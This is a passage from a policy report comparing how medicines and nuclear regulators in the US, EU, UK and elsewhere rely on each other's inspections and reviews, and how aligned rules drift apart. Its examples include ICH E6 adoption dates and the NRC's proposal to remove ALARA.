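Nobody has published a full count of the inspections the agreement avoided. The best estimate is for 2019, when the FDA cut its routine inspections in the EU by 25% because of the agreement, according to RAPS's *FDA reports on drug quality oversight trends*. That fiscal year, the FDA used 109 inspections by EU authorities alongside 1,258 of its own, and moved some of its effort to other parts of the world (FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* (2020)). It still read each European report and classified the result itself, so it kept part of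 the judgement.

The FDA used a record 198 inspections by partner regulators in fiscal year 2024, according to GMP Publishing's *FDA*, and 61 in 2025, according to the agency's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. For the same year, however, the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* gives 392 recognised routine inspections, 368 in the EU and 24 in the UK, which has a separate agreement with the US. The *Annual Report* also covers veterinary medicines and more biological products, but this may not account for such a large difference.

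A recognised inspection does not always replace an American one either. If French inspectors visit a factory that the FDA had no plans to visit that year, the FDA gains information but does not save a trip. In fiscal year 2025 it still carried out 227 inspections of drug and device factories in the EU, though the agreement does not cover devices. According to ECA Academy's *More FDA Inspections again*, an industry survey found that FDA inspections in the EU increased in 2023 and that the agreement would have covered about three-quarters of them. Part of the increase may be a backlog from the pandemic, but the increase still suggests that inspectors who keep the right to visit will sometimes use it.

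Recognition also helped the FDA check factories that its inspectors could not visit because of pandemic restrictions. In fiscal year 2021 it used partners' reports on these factories, including some outside the partners' own countries, according to FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. Since October 2025, after a pilot, the EU's national authorities may also postpone their own inspection of a factory outside both the EU and the US, such as one in India, if the FDA has inspected it. They decide case by case.

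### Whether the same evidence leads to the same decision

The inspection agreement covers how a factory makes a drug, not whether the drug should be approved. Several studies have compared the FDA's and EMA's approval decisions. Kashoki and colleagues, who worked at the two agencies, examined 107 new drug applications that both received between 2014 and 2016. The agencies' first decisions matched in 91% of cases, and the figure rose to 98% after companies resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination, according to Paquet. Brennan (2019) reports in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* that the agencies ultimately disagreed about only two drugs, corifollitropin alfa and ataluren, which EMA had approved and the FDA had not.

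When the agencies differed over approval, the type of approval or the approved use, the most common reason was that they drew different conclusions about how well the drug worked. The second most common was that they had received different clinical data. According to EMA, companies often filed with it later, so it saw extra trials or longer follow-up and was then more likely than the FDA to grant a full approval or a broader use. The FDA approved most of its second-attempt drugs using additional data that EMA had already seen during its first review. The two agencies also raised very similar scientific questions about the same applications, which is the best evidence that shared standards shape how reviewers think.

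The 91% agreement rate needs some care, because agencies approve most applications and agreement means less when the outcome is predictable. If two agencies each approved nine out of ten applications at random, both would approve 81% and both would refuse 1%, so they would agree on 82%.

*Considering Global Development* offers such a test, covering 176 requests that companies made to both agencies for special support programmes for drugs that promise a major advance. The agencies granted about half of the requests and agreed on 64%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. For 58 of the drugs on which they differed, the researchers checked internal records and found that the agencies had received different data in only seven cases. The main reason for disagreement was a difference in how each agency ran its programme in 13 other cases, and a difference in the treatments available to patients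 in the two regions in four.

Two agencies may approve the same drug for different patients. *Discrepancies in the therapeutic indications* reports notable differences in the approved use of 15 of 36 new cancer drugs (42%). The maturity of the data did not explain these differences, which suggests that the agencies judged similar evidence differently.

Kim and colleagues checked whether EMA and the Australian and Japanese regulators had followed the FDA in granting an expedited approval and in using the same main trial, outcome measure, patient group and data cut-off date. All of these matched for one of EMA's 28 approvals (4%), five of Australia's 18 (28%) and none of Japan's 15. This is a very strict standard, since a regulator that waited six months and used the newer data counts as diverging. The outcome measure was almost always the same, but the patient group often differed, partly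 because Japan's regulator analysed Japanese patients separately.

Two regulators may receive different results for the same trial. RAPS reported on a comparison of trial results that companies had submitted to both agencies. The figures for the main outcome differed in 13 of 19 trials, and by more than 10% in six of them. Later data may account for some of these differences. A regulator that wants to rely on another's review therefore has to check that both the product and the trial results match.

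Some disagreements between regulators are purely matters of judgement. The FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease because patients in a trial had made fewer hospital visits for painful crises. EMA's committee concluded in 2019 that the main study had not shown that the drug reduced crises or hospital visits. A country relying on another regulator's review would have approved or refused the drug depending on whether it followed the FDA or EMA.

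Shared evidence standards seem to help regulators agree on which studies they want and which outcomes count. They have less effect on how much uncertainty a regulator will tolerate and which patients it approves a drug for. None of these studies compares agencies that share ICH's guidelines with agencies that don't, so they cannot measure how much of the agreement the guidelines caused. EMA attributes the agreement to closer cooperation with the FDA since 2003, including joint expert groups, and this cooperation may matter as much as the guidelines.

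The gap may be widening for rare diseases. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) describes growing differences between the US and the EU. In some cases, the FDA approved a drug and EMA did not. In others, EMA authorised the drug but the EU did not give it "orphan" status, which carries commercial incentives for rare-disease treatments. These latter cases are weak evidence of disagreement about whether a drug works.

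### The order in which acceptance came

The voluntary inspection scheme and its common guide to good manufacturing practice came first. A 1998 treaty under which regulators were to accept each other's inspections had little effect, although many European inspectorates already shared that guide. Acceptance worked only after Congress had given the FDA the legal power to rely on foreign inspections and the FDA had assessed each country. Regulators also ran checks before later extensions, with new assessments for veterinary medicines and a pilot before the EU relied on FDA inspections in other countries.

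Cooperation on reviews developed in a looser order than cooperation on inspections. The common technical document was in use by 2003, the Access Consortium formed in 2007, and Orbis and the British procedure came much later. Regulators checked each other most thoroughly where they planned to stop doing the work themselves, as the FDA did with European inspectorates. They could start sharing reviews without first assessing every partner that thoroughly, probably because each kept the final decision and could correct for a weak review.

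Common guidelines came before acceptance in all of these cases, but did not guarantee it. EMA and the FDA have worked from the same guidelines for decades and agree on nearly every new drug, yet neither accepts the other's approval in place of its own.

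## How far nuclear regulators accept each other's reactor reviews

Nuclear regulators have compared their reviews of new reactor designs since 2006 and sometimes use each other's technical work. Each country still decides for itself whether a company may build a reactor, and it has more reasons to do so than when it approves a medicine.

### Why a reactor licence stays national

A licence covers a plant at a particular site. An earthquake or flood risk that engineers can ignore at one site may be the main danger at another. In Poland, the investor has to report on earthquakes, geology, water and the local population, according to *Nuward Joint Early Review* (2025), written by six European regulators. A foreign review of the reactor design cannot replace this site assessment.

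Liability also stays with the country that hosts the plant. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear liability, the operator compensates victims, and claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. Governments often add public money to the compensation. Victims cannot use these conventions to claim from a foreign regulator that approved the same design.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves responsibility for a plant's safety with the state that has jurisdiction over it, and national courts can review how the authorities used their powers. In the Netherlands, anyone may comment on a draft licence for six weeks, and objectors can then appeal to the country's highest administrative court. The Dutch regulator would have to defend its own reasons there, and citing a foreign approval would probably not be enough.

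Some countries also require political consent. Under the Finnish law in force in 2023, the government first had to decide that a new plant was in line with "the overall good of society", and parliament could reject that decision. The company could apply for a construction licence only after that.

These reasons apply less to engineering. A parliamentary vote does not affect whether a cooling system removes enough heat from a reactor, so most cooperation between regulators deals with reactor design.

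### How regulators write a common position

In 2005 the American, French and Finnish regulators were cooperating on licensing the EPR, a large reactor from the French company Areva. Their work became the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) in 2006. It started with 10 regulators and had 16 by 2017, according to MDEP's *Phase 1 Summary Report*. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs the secretariat. Six working groups each covered one reactor design, and three others covered digital controls, engineering codes, and inspections of component manufacturers.

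A working group can record its agreement in a common position, drawing on international standards, national guidance and its members' own reviews. It sends the agreed text to the programme's governing board for endorsement, and the NEA then publishes it. Regulators do not have to follow a common position, and those that want to adopt one do so through their country's usual procedures, according to MDEP's *Annual Report Covering Activities from July 2024 to June 2025* (2026).

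The cover page of a common position can list separately the regulators that took part in the discussions, those that support the text, those that have no objection and those that disagree. The 2020 common position on the EPR's control systems lists China, Finland, France, Sweden and the UK as supporters and no regulator as disagreeing. India had no objection, but its EPR project had not yet reached a design review.

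A common position with no recorded objections is weak evidence that the regulators agreed on everything. According to MDEP's *EPR Working Group Closure Report* (2021), differences between members' legal frameworks sometimes prevented the group from producing a common position, or limited it to general terms. The group then wrote a technical report on the reasons for the differences. Serious disagreements were therefore less likely to reach the stage where a regulator could record an objection.

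### The EPR's control systems

A reactor's control systems run the plant in normal conditions, and its safety systems take over when something goes wrong. The two kinds of system need to be independent, because a safety system that fails together with the control system cannot protect the plant.

The original EPR design had many data links between the reactor's control and safety systems. Finland's regulator asked for more information in December 2008, according to AREVA's *Communication from nuclear safety authorities* (2009). The British regulator, then part of the Health and Safety Executive, raised a formal issue in April 2009 in HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009). On 2 November 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected that the design "doesn't comply with the independence principle" in ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement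 on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009). AREVA and the companies planning to build the reactors agreed to change the design.

All three regulators had already raised concerns in their own reviews, so the main effect of the joint statement was probably to show Areva that it could not satisfy one regulator with an argument the others would reject. The regulators expected similar changes in each country but accepted that the systems backing up the safety systems might differ, provided the level of safety was equally high.

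MDEP's EPR group expanded the statement into *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2010), which it revised in 2020. The revised version has eight positions. The regulators agreed, for example, that designers should keep safety systems simple, that independence between systems is essential, and that a less important system must not be able to disable a more important one. They also reported that none of them had found significant problems with the digital platform that runs the most important safety functions, although some had examined it in more depth than others.

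Some of the group's concerns led to guidance for other reactors. Existing rules barely covered simplicity because nobody had an objective definition of it, so the group asked MDEP's working group on digital controls to take up the subject. The working group published a general position on simplicity in 2013, then positions on small digital devices inside equipment such as circuit breakers in 2014 and on systems that switch on when they should not in 2017.

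In the 2010 version, the regulators' first position was that they would coordinate decisions, as far as possible, to support a standard EPR control system. They dropped that commitment from the 2020 version and moved the differences between countries into the background section. By then China had two EPRs in operation, so standardising the control systems would have meant altering finished plants.

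The versions for Finland, France, the UK and China still differed in their backup systems, the rules for which command takes priority when two systems send conflicting ones, the safety classes of equipment, and how far designers trusted digital platforms with safety functions. MDEP attributes the differences partly to regulators' expectations and partly to the preferences of customers and designers. The British version, for instance, has a safety system that uses no computers, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It would still work if one software fault disabled all the digital systems.

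China, Finland, France and the UK each published their own safety evaluation of the EPR reactor design and granted their own licences for it. The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) reports that regulators could rely to some extent on each other's conclusions without repeating all the work, but does not estimate how much work this saved.

### What MDEP produced and why most founders left

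Between 2006 and 2021, the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) published 39 common positions and 43 technical reports. Its members also reached the same verdict on some designs. For example, the American, British and Chinese regulators each found the AP1000, an American reactor, acceptable under their own rules. But the group that compared eight versions of the advanced boiling water reactor found seven notable differences in how the versions deal with severe accidents, so regulators in different countries were not always reviewing the same design.

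MDEP's regulators came closest to sharing the work itself when they inspected component manufacturers. One regulator inspected a factory under its own rules, and inspectors from other countries took an active part. The visiting regulators could then use any results relevant to their own requirements.

In 2019 MDEP's policy group decided to end the programme in its existing form by 2022, because the EPR group and two others would have finished their planned work by then. The members considered the programme a success, but they listed several problems:

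- The biggest obstacle to taking part was that regulators had more urgent work at home.
- Countries were at different stages of their projects, so a subject that was urgent for one could be irrelevant to another.
- Companies' confidential information was hard to share, and the EPR group only partly achieved its aim of sharing detailed design information.
- Industry representatives were essential for some questions, but their presence could stifle discussion between regulators.

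The members also concluded that they should not try to make all their requirements identical. They found it more realistic to reduce differences gradually in specific areas.

Participation also depended on national plans, since a regulator has little reason to spend its experts' time on a reactor it won't be licensing. Canada left the EPR group in 2012 after completing its review, the US left in 2016 after suspending its own, and Sweden left in 2019 when its project ended.

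A new management board took over the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) in 2022, with working groups on only two reactor designs, one Russian and one Chinese. Eight regulators had planned the new programme, including those of Finland and the UK, which are not current members. The current members are the regulators of Argentina, China, Hungary, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. In November 2024 MDEP started two more groups, one on gas-cooled reactors and one on small reactors cooled by ordinary water. In the year to June 2025 its board provisionally approved two technical reports, and a working group was finishing a common position.

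The founders remained interested in cooperation despite the departures. They transferred the work on digital controls, engineering codes and the EPR to an NEA committee, and several began reviewing small reactors in smaller groups.

### The joint early review of NUWARD

From June 2022 to June 2023, the French, Finnish and Czech nuclear regulators and their technical support organisations jointly reviewed an early version of NUWARD, a small modular reactor designed by the French company EDF. Manufacturers hope to build reactors of this type in series from standard parts. The regulators published their conclusions in the *NUWARD SMR Joint Early Review Pilot Phase Closure Report* (2023).

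They chose six topics: the safety objectives, the list of accidents the design must withstand, cooling systems that work without pumps, the computer codes for safety calculations, two reactors sharing one building, and estimates of accident probabilities. For each topic, EDF sent documents at least a month before a technical meeting and answered the regulators' questions there. About a month later, the regulators compared their conclusions and then gave EDF a joint summary of where they agreed and disagreed, with reasons for disagreement where relevant.

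Each regulator judged the design against its own national rules, and the group did not write common acceptance criteria, so each could keep its own view. The results were not binding and did not replace any later licensing review.

The regulators agreed, for example, that the two reactors could share systems if sharing benefited safety. Their disagreement about spare equipment mattered more for the design. Suppose one pump is enough to cool a reactor. The N+1 rule, which France and Czechia can accept with justification, requires two pumps in case one fails. Finland's N+2 rule requires three, in case one fails while another is out for maintenance. Meeting the Finnish rule could have required significant changes to NUWARD. The Finnish regulator was seriously considering changing the rule as part of a wider reform, so an early review can also lead a regulator to reconsider its own requirements.

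The Dutch, Polish and Swedish regulators joined in a second phase. After catching up on the first six topics, they worked with the others on four more: accidents beyond the original design, containment and the spread of radioactivity, prevention of accidental chain reactions, and electrical and control systems.

All six regulators belong to WENRA, the association behind the reference levels, and their laws and decrees were already very similar. Most of the differences they found came from guidance or how each regulator interpreted it.

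| Subject | Shared expectation | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pipes from the reactor circuit through the containment wall | Two ways to close the pipe, one inside and one outside | Whether a check valve, which closes by itself when the flow reverses, counts as one of them |
| Electrical and control systems | Use different kinds of equipment, so that one fault cannot disable everything | How different the equipment must be |
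| Safety systems | Keep working if one component fails | Finland and the Netherlands are stricter, especially for accidents beyond the original design |
| Fuel melting in the storage pool | The applicant must address it | Five regulators expect the design to practically eliminate it; Poland expects the safety case to consider it |
| Accident probabilities | Estimate the risks of damage to the reactor core and of a radioactive release | The Netherlands also requires an estimate of the harm to the public |

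The Dutch requirement comes from a national rule that also applies to other industries. Labour law can similarly affect how many exits a containment needs. Nuclear regulators cannot remove such differences by agreeing among themselves.

EDF's subsidiary told the regulators that it had found no contradictory requirements, and that differences in the binding rules mostly reflected how cautious each country was. If so, a designer could in principle satisfy every country by meeting the strictest rule on each point. But the regulators had warned after the first phase that designing one reactor to meet every national practice may not be feasible, or may not make the reactor safer overall.

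Confidentiality limited what the regulators could discuss and publish. EDF's subsidiary signed a separate non-disclosure agreement with each regulator because national rules on public access to information differed. Protection against aircraft crashes was too sensitive to discuss openly, and EDF asked the regulators not to publish the joint summaries from the first phase.

In July 2024, during the second phase, EDF announced that it would redesign the reactor in response to feedback from potential customers, according to World Nuclear News' *Second phase of Nuward review completed*. The regulators continued to review the original version and expect EDF to use their conclusions in the new one. No country has licensed either version, so nobody knows whether the joint review will shorten licensing. At the start, the Czech side needed ten experts and found the workload heavier than expected,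 and the French side used more resources than a national review would have needed.

Finland's regulator has since invited the Czech, Polish, Swedish and Ukrainian regulators to examine the concept for the LDR-50, a small Finnish reactor for heating buildings, with the help of an assessment it had already drafted. None of them found a fundamental obstacle. But an inspector at the Finnish regulator concluded that using one country's assessment in another is "not straightforward" and that a regulator has to plan for it when preparing the original assessment, according to World Nuclear News' *International safety review of Finnish SMR design completed*.

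### American, Canadian and British cooperation

The American and Canadian regulators have gone further by working together on designs that companies were trying to build. They have jointly reviewed aspects of several small or advanced reactors, including X-energy's Xe-100, Terrestrial Energy's IMSR and GE Vernova's BWRX-300, according to Haynes Boone's *Aligning Nuclear Regulatory Efforts Under the Technology Prosperity Deal*. In September 2022, they signed a charter to share expertise and avoid duplicating work on the BWRX-300. An American and a Canadian utility were working together on that design, so they had a reason to keep it standard.

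The UK joined the US and Canada in cooperating on reactor reviews through a memorandum on 12 March 2024. The NRC's *Memorandum of Cooperation* allows each regulator to consider the others' results when it gives feedback to a manufacturer or recommends a decision. It does not change any country's law or oblige a regulator to accept another's result.

British assessors used the arrangement in their review of the BWRX-300. ONR's *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2026) mentions a joint American and Canadian review of new construction techniques and a detailed Canadian review of how reliably the reactor shuts down. ONR says this material "significantly benefited" its own assessment.

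UK review times give a rough idea of whether sharing findings helped. The second step of the British assessment, which looks for fundamental problems in a design, took 12 months for the BWRX-300 and 16 for the Rolls-Royce SMR. For Holtec's SMR-300, ONR expected to finish it about 20 months after the first step. ONR was the first regulator to formally assess that reactor, so it had few foreign findings to use. This is the order we would expect if sharing saves time, but three designs from three companies are very weak evidence, because differences in the quality of the companies' documents could also explain it.

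The BWRX-300 assessment, which ended in December 2025, did not grant a licence. After Britain chose a different design for its first small reactor project, ONR greatly reduced its part in the cooperation. As in MDEP, a regulator's involvement depended on whether its country planned to build the reactor.

In September 2025 the UK and the US made a more ambitious plan, which aims to finish design reviews within two years and site licensing within one. Each regulator would lead on parts of a review, and where one had already assessed a design, the other would accept as much of that work as possible, according to NRC's *U.S., U.K. Nuclear Regulators Renew, Expand Cooperation* (2025). Each regulator must still check the other's work and make an independent decision, so in practice this is reliance, although the two governments' announcement uses the words "mutually recognize". The British medicines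 procedure with "recognition" in its name is also reliance in practice.

World Nuclear News' *Raft of US-UK nuclear deals ahead of Trump visit* reported that the plan could cut the time to obtain a licence from three or four years to about two. This was a forecast, and the regulators have not published a measured saving. The SMR-300 could be the first real test. The British assessment is complete, and in February 2026 the American regulator accepted an application to build two of the reactors in Michigan. The American regulator expects to finish its safety and environmental reviews by early to mid-2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Holtec SMR design clears key UK regulatory stage*.

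By late 2026, nuclear regulators had accepted parts of each other's technical evaluations as evidence, but their published agreements did not commit any of them to accept a foreign design approval in place of its own.

### What medicines regulators have that nuclear regulators lack

Medicines regulators do not accept each other's approvals either, but they use each other's reviews far more often. Project Orbis alone led to 101 American approvals of cancer drugs in about five years, while the working groups of the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) covered six reactor designs in 15 years. With so few reactors to review, regulators have little chance to refine a procedure, and a company gains less from a common process that it may use only once or twice.

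Reactor safety cases have no equivalent of the common technical document, the shared format that made joint drug reviews practical. After the first NUWARD phase, the regulators advised manufacturers to use internationally known terms, define their abbreviations in every document and explain how a design meets international standards. They probably would not have needed to give this advice if companies already used a common format.

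How far a regulator can rely on another's review also depends on whether the reactor is the same in both countries. The EPR's backup systems and safety classes differed from country to country, so a French conclusion about its control systems did not automatically apply to the British plant.

Nuclear regulators also lack shared acceptance criteria. In the pump example, the Finnish regulator could use a French calculation showing that one pump provides enough cooling, but not the French conclusion that two pumps are sufficient. Medicines regulators have no common threshold for a drug's benefit either, but they do share criteria for factory inspections, where the EU and the US went furthest in accepting each other's work. The NUWARD regulators thought the lack of common criteria protected their independence, but it also means each will have to judge the same evidence again.

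Since 2022, the IAEA has been trying to supply some of the missing parts. One of its working groups has drafted guidance on how a regulator can use a design review that an experienced foreign regulator has already completed, and is now turning that guidance into practical tools. Because the tools cover the review procedure, regulators could use them even while their safety requirements still differ.

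## How aligned rules drift apart

Once regulators have aligned their rules, they have to work to keep them aligned. Countries may bring a revised text into effect on different dates, inspectors and companies may start to interpret the same words differently, and a government may decide to leave the shared approach. Late adoption usually corrects itself. Different interpretations can persist for decades without anyone changing a rule, and a deliberate departure lasts as long as the government wants it to.

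### Different dates for the same text

ICH's E6 guideline on good clinical practice sets out how companies and doctors should run clinical trials so that participants are safe and the results are reliable. It dates from 1996, and ICH began work on the latest revision, E6(R3), in 2019 (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*). The revision puts more emphasis on proportionality, or fitting the checks to each trial's risks. ICH adopted it on 6 January 2025, and its members then chose their own dates for putting it into effect.

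| Regulator | Date | Time since ICH adopted the text | What the regulator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 23 July 2025 | Six and a half months | Put it into effect |
| Switzerland | 15 August 2025 | Seven months | Put it into effect |
| US | 9 September 2025 | Eight months | Published it as final guidance |
| UK | 12 January 2026 | Twelve months | Published its own annotations to the text |
| Canada | 1 April 2026 | Almost fifteen months | Put it into effect |

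The EU date comes from EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice* and the Canadian one from Health Canada (2025). The other three come from The CRC Toolkit, a website for trial staff, and are a little less certain. The site lists 11 June 2025 as the day the previous version lapsed, but that version applied in the EU until 22 July, according to *Revised Good Clinical Practice Guideline ICH E6 (R3)* (2025), a notice from HPRA, the Irish medicines regulator.

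A company that started a trial in both Germany and Canada in October 2025 therefore worked under two versions of the same guideline for about six months. It could have followed the newer version in both countries, but a Canadian inspector might still have expected a check that the newer version leaves to the company's judgement.

Most of these regulators gave companies some warning. EMA had set its date by the end of January 2025, and Health Canada announced its own five and a half months ahead. The FDA was harder to predict because it published a draft in May 2023 but, as of the end of February 2025, had not said whether it would endorse the final text, according to the lawyers Kim and Livornese (2025) in *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline*.

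ICH also issued the revision in parts, starting with the principles and the annex on ordinary trials. A second annex, on less traditional trial designs, was due later. Each regulator therefore has to adopt the revision twice, and the dates can diverge both times. Even so, the gap of just over eight months between the EU and Canada is short compared with the 14 years between the European and American mandates for the common technical document.

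### How often a text can change: an illustration

The effect of late adoption depends on how soon the next revision arrives, as a simple model illustrates. The model is not an estimate for any real field.

Suppose that t years after a revision, the share of countries that have adopted it is

1 − exp(−t/τ)

The constant τ (tau) sets the pace, and 63% of countries have adopted the text after τ years. Suppose also that the drafters replace the text every T years. The average level of adoption over the whole period between two revisions is then

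1 − (τ/T)(1 − exp(−T/τ))

With τ = 3 years and a new text every six years, 86% of countries have adopted each text by the time the next one comes out, and the average share that has adopted the current text over those six years is about 57%. If the drafters replace the text every year, these figures fall to 28% and about 15%.

| Years between revisions (T) | Average adoption if τ is 3 years | Average adoption if τ is 1 year |
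|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 37% |
| 6 | 57% | 83% |
| 14 | 79% | 93% |

The last row roughly matches the record of E6, which ICH has replaced twice in 29 years. The first row is closer to a field such as AI, where test methods can change within a year. Even regulators that adopted texts three times as fast would then average only 37%.

The model's most important assumption is that each revision restarts adoption from zero for the parts it changes. Revisions usually change only part of a text. If a revision changes 30% of it and countries have already adopted the rest, adoption of the whole text averages about 87% over a six-year cycle. The model also assumes that countries adopt at a steady pace and never repeal what they have adopted.

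Three years is a plausible value for τ where regulators have to amend national rules. WENRA changed 101 of its 342 levels in 2014, and about 11% of all levels were still missing a little over three years later. If all the missing levels were among those changed, countries had adopted about 63% of the changes, which gives a τ of just over three years. The five regulators in the E6 table were much faster, probably because most of them could adopt the text as guidance without changing a law.

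Making smaller, more frequent revisions doesn't by itself raise average adoption. Drafters who rewrite a different sixth of the text every year still replace each part every six years, so average adoption is still 57%. They do avoid the low point just after a complete rewrite, when no country has adopted any of the new text. The average rises only if drafters leave each part unchanged for longer, as WENRA now plans to do, or countries adopt changes faster.

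### The same words, read differently

Rules can also drift apart while their text stays the same. American radiation rules, for example, set fixed limits on the dose that a worker or a member of the public may receive. Below those limits, nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material must keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This principle comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body whose recommendations many countries use. The ICRP's 1959 version was "as low as practicable".

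These words do not specify how much money a facility should spend to avoid a given dose. American regulators measure the benefit in person-rem, where one person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. The NRC suggests $5,200 per person-rem as a reasonable cost, according to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026). Suppose a shield costs $80,000 and spares ten workers one rem each, which comes to $8,000 per person-rem. A plant using the NRC's figure would not buy it, but a plant willing to spend $10,000 per person-rem would.

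In the radiation rule it proposed in July 2026, the NRC reports that companies' own figures vary widely and are generally well above the agency's. It says the test of reasonableness gradually became an expectation that facilities would use any available means to reduce doses, however small the gain. It also says the wording leaves room for selective or inconsistent enforcement. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, has also complained that facilities minimise doses instead of weighing costs against benefits.

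The NRC had a motive to find this problem, because a presidential order had told it to reconsider the principle. In 2021 it had rejected three petitions that asked it, among other things, to drop ALARA, saying that a facility only had to take reasonable measures and did not have to reach the lowest possible dose. Plants may also spend heavily for other reasons, such as keeping experienced workers far below the annual dose limit so that they are available for a long repair.

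The uneven spending is plausible. These companies all answer to the same regulator and follow the same sentence, so interpretations are likely to differ at least as much between countries. The regulators who reviewed the NUWARD reactor had very similar laws but disagreed about whether a check valve counts as a way to close a pipe.

### The American overhaul of nuclear rules

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale. The order set a policy of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. According to an NRC meeting notice, the order required the agency to propose new rules by 23 February 2026 and finish them by 23 November 2026.

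The order singled out the linear no-threshold model, the scientific assumption behind ALARA. Under this model, the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, and no dose is entirely safe. Scientists estimate the risk from groups such as atomic bomb survivors and extend the line down to low doses. They cannot easily check the estimate at low doses, because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers and a few extra cases would not show up. The order described the model and ALARA as lacking a "sound scientific basis". It told the NRC to consider "determinate" limits instead, meaning fixed doses below which facilities would not have to reduce exposure further.

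American rules had already drifted from international advice. The NRC based its last major revision, in 1991, largely on ICRP's 1977 recommendations. ICRP then lowered its recommended limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2 rem a year over five years, but the NRC kept 5 rem. In 2008 NRC staff recommended moving towards ICRP's latest advice, published the year before. The commissioners supported some of this work but in 2012 refused to develop a lower worker limit. Most comments on a 2014 notice opposed the changes, and the NRC dropped the project in 2016. No one had ordered the NRC to depart from ICRP's advice at that time, but the agency repeatedly decided that the benefit of adopting the newer recommendations did not justify the cost.

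The July 2026 proposal keeps more of the shared science than the order seemed to encourage. The NRC found that no alternative to the linear model had enough scientific support for use in regulation. It also rejected determinate limits for cancer risk, partly because a 2020 analysis suggested that a safe threshold, if one exists, would be no higher than 1 rem, far below the 5 rem that workers may receive each year. NRC (2026) emphasised that the dose limits for workers and the public would stay the same.

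The NRC would remove ALARA from the regulations and replace it with a "graded approach", in which duties begin at set doses. Above 0.1 rem a year, for example, a facility must train its radiation workers, and above 0.5 rem it must monitor each worker's dose. Below the dose limit, the facility would no longer have to reduce doses as far as reasonably achievable, and it could use cost figures to show that further protection was unreasonable. Workers could also exceed some annual limits if their total over several years stayed within bounds, and the agency could approve higher public limits case by case.

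The NRC estimates that removing the ALARA duty would save industry about $9.5 million a year, a small sum for a change that the agency defends partly by arguing that ALARA has stifled innovation. The saving may be small because facilities can keep their present programmes, which would still comply, so many may change little. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical or practical basis for the change. An Associated Press article, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026), raised the possibility that doses could creep closer to the limits. The NRC expects its remaining rules and industry practice to prevent this, but that practice developed under the duty the agency plans to remove.

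The proposal also shows how a regulator can depart from a shared principle while maintaining that it still complies. The IAEA's radiation safety standard and the Convention on Nuclear Safety both include the principle of keeping exposures as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). The NRC argues that its graded approach meets the standard's description of "optimization", and therefore the convention as well, even though the agency itself defines optimization as ALARA. It reconciles the two by treating compliance with its own regulations as evidence that a facility has optimized. The rule can take effect without any other country accepting this reading.

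By late 2026 the NRC had adopted several procedural changes, but the radiation rule was still a proposal.

| Change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies may support a commercial application with evidence from reactors that the Energy or War Department has authorised | Final rule, October 2026 |
| Faster hearings when someone contests a licence: about a year for most cases, six months for the simplest | Final rule, October 2026 |
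| The independent safety committee concentrates on novel and safety-significant issues | Rule announced in November 2026 |
| ALARA removed from radiation rules | Proposed July 2026; final rule planned for 17 February 2027 |
| Changes to reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting | Proposed July 2026; final rule planned for 26 February 2027 |

The planned dates come from Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) and are current as of 1 September. The NRC published most of its proposals after the February 2026 deadline. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that the agency considers the changes in the reactor licensing proposal its most significant in years. The Energy Department moved faster, dropping ALARA for its own reactors and contractors by January 2026. It did so without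 a public rule-making and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, without a direct replacement.

The new rule on evidence from other departments lets the NRC rely on reactor tests done elsewhere in the same government. A company has to identify every difference that could affect safety between the test reactor and the commercial one, including differences in site, and the NRC still makes its own evaluation, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). If the test reactor ran under the Energy Department's rules, its design may reflect radiation standards that no longer include ALARA.

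These changes also matter to foreign regulators that use American reviews. The independent committee that advises the NRC on reactor hazards will now concentrate its reviews on matters such as first-of-a-kind designs and emerging safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). British assessors who want to use an American review under the two countries' September 2025 plan may have to check whether the committee examined the design. If the radiation proposal becomes final, they will also have to check which dose rules the designer followed. Assessors who once had to compare only the plants could then have to compare the regulations too.

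### UK medicines rules after Brexit

When the UK left the EU in January 2020, it also left the system in which the EMA adopts ICH guidelines for every member state. The MHRA became a full ICH member in May 2022, so it is among the later members in ICH's survey, although British companies had worked with the guidelines for decades.

The MHRA can now write its own rules for trials, but it has used that freedom sparingly on E6. It kept ICH's text and added British annotations, which it published almost six months after the new version took effect in the EU. Companies have to check the annotations as well as the shared text, so differences could build up in the annotations. The MHRA calls itself the UK's "sovereign medicines regulator", yet its guidance on trials describes regulators' commitment to implement ICH's final guidelines as key to the process.

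Britain has diverged more in matters that ICH's guidelines leave to each country, such as how a regulator uses foreign approvals. The MHRA built its International Recognition Procedure to make use of those approvals. The EU did not need such a procedure because its members already share a system for approving medicines.

One guideline and one procedure show that a country can leave a binding system and keep much of its technical text, though they cannot show how far British medicines law as a whole has moved. In nuclear regulation, by contrast, the US remains a party to the convention but proposes to remove a principle that the convention contains.

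### What slows drift

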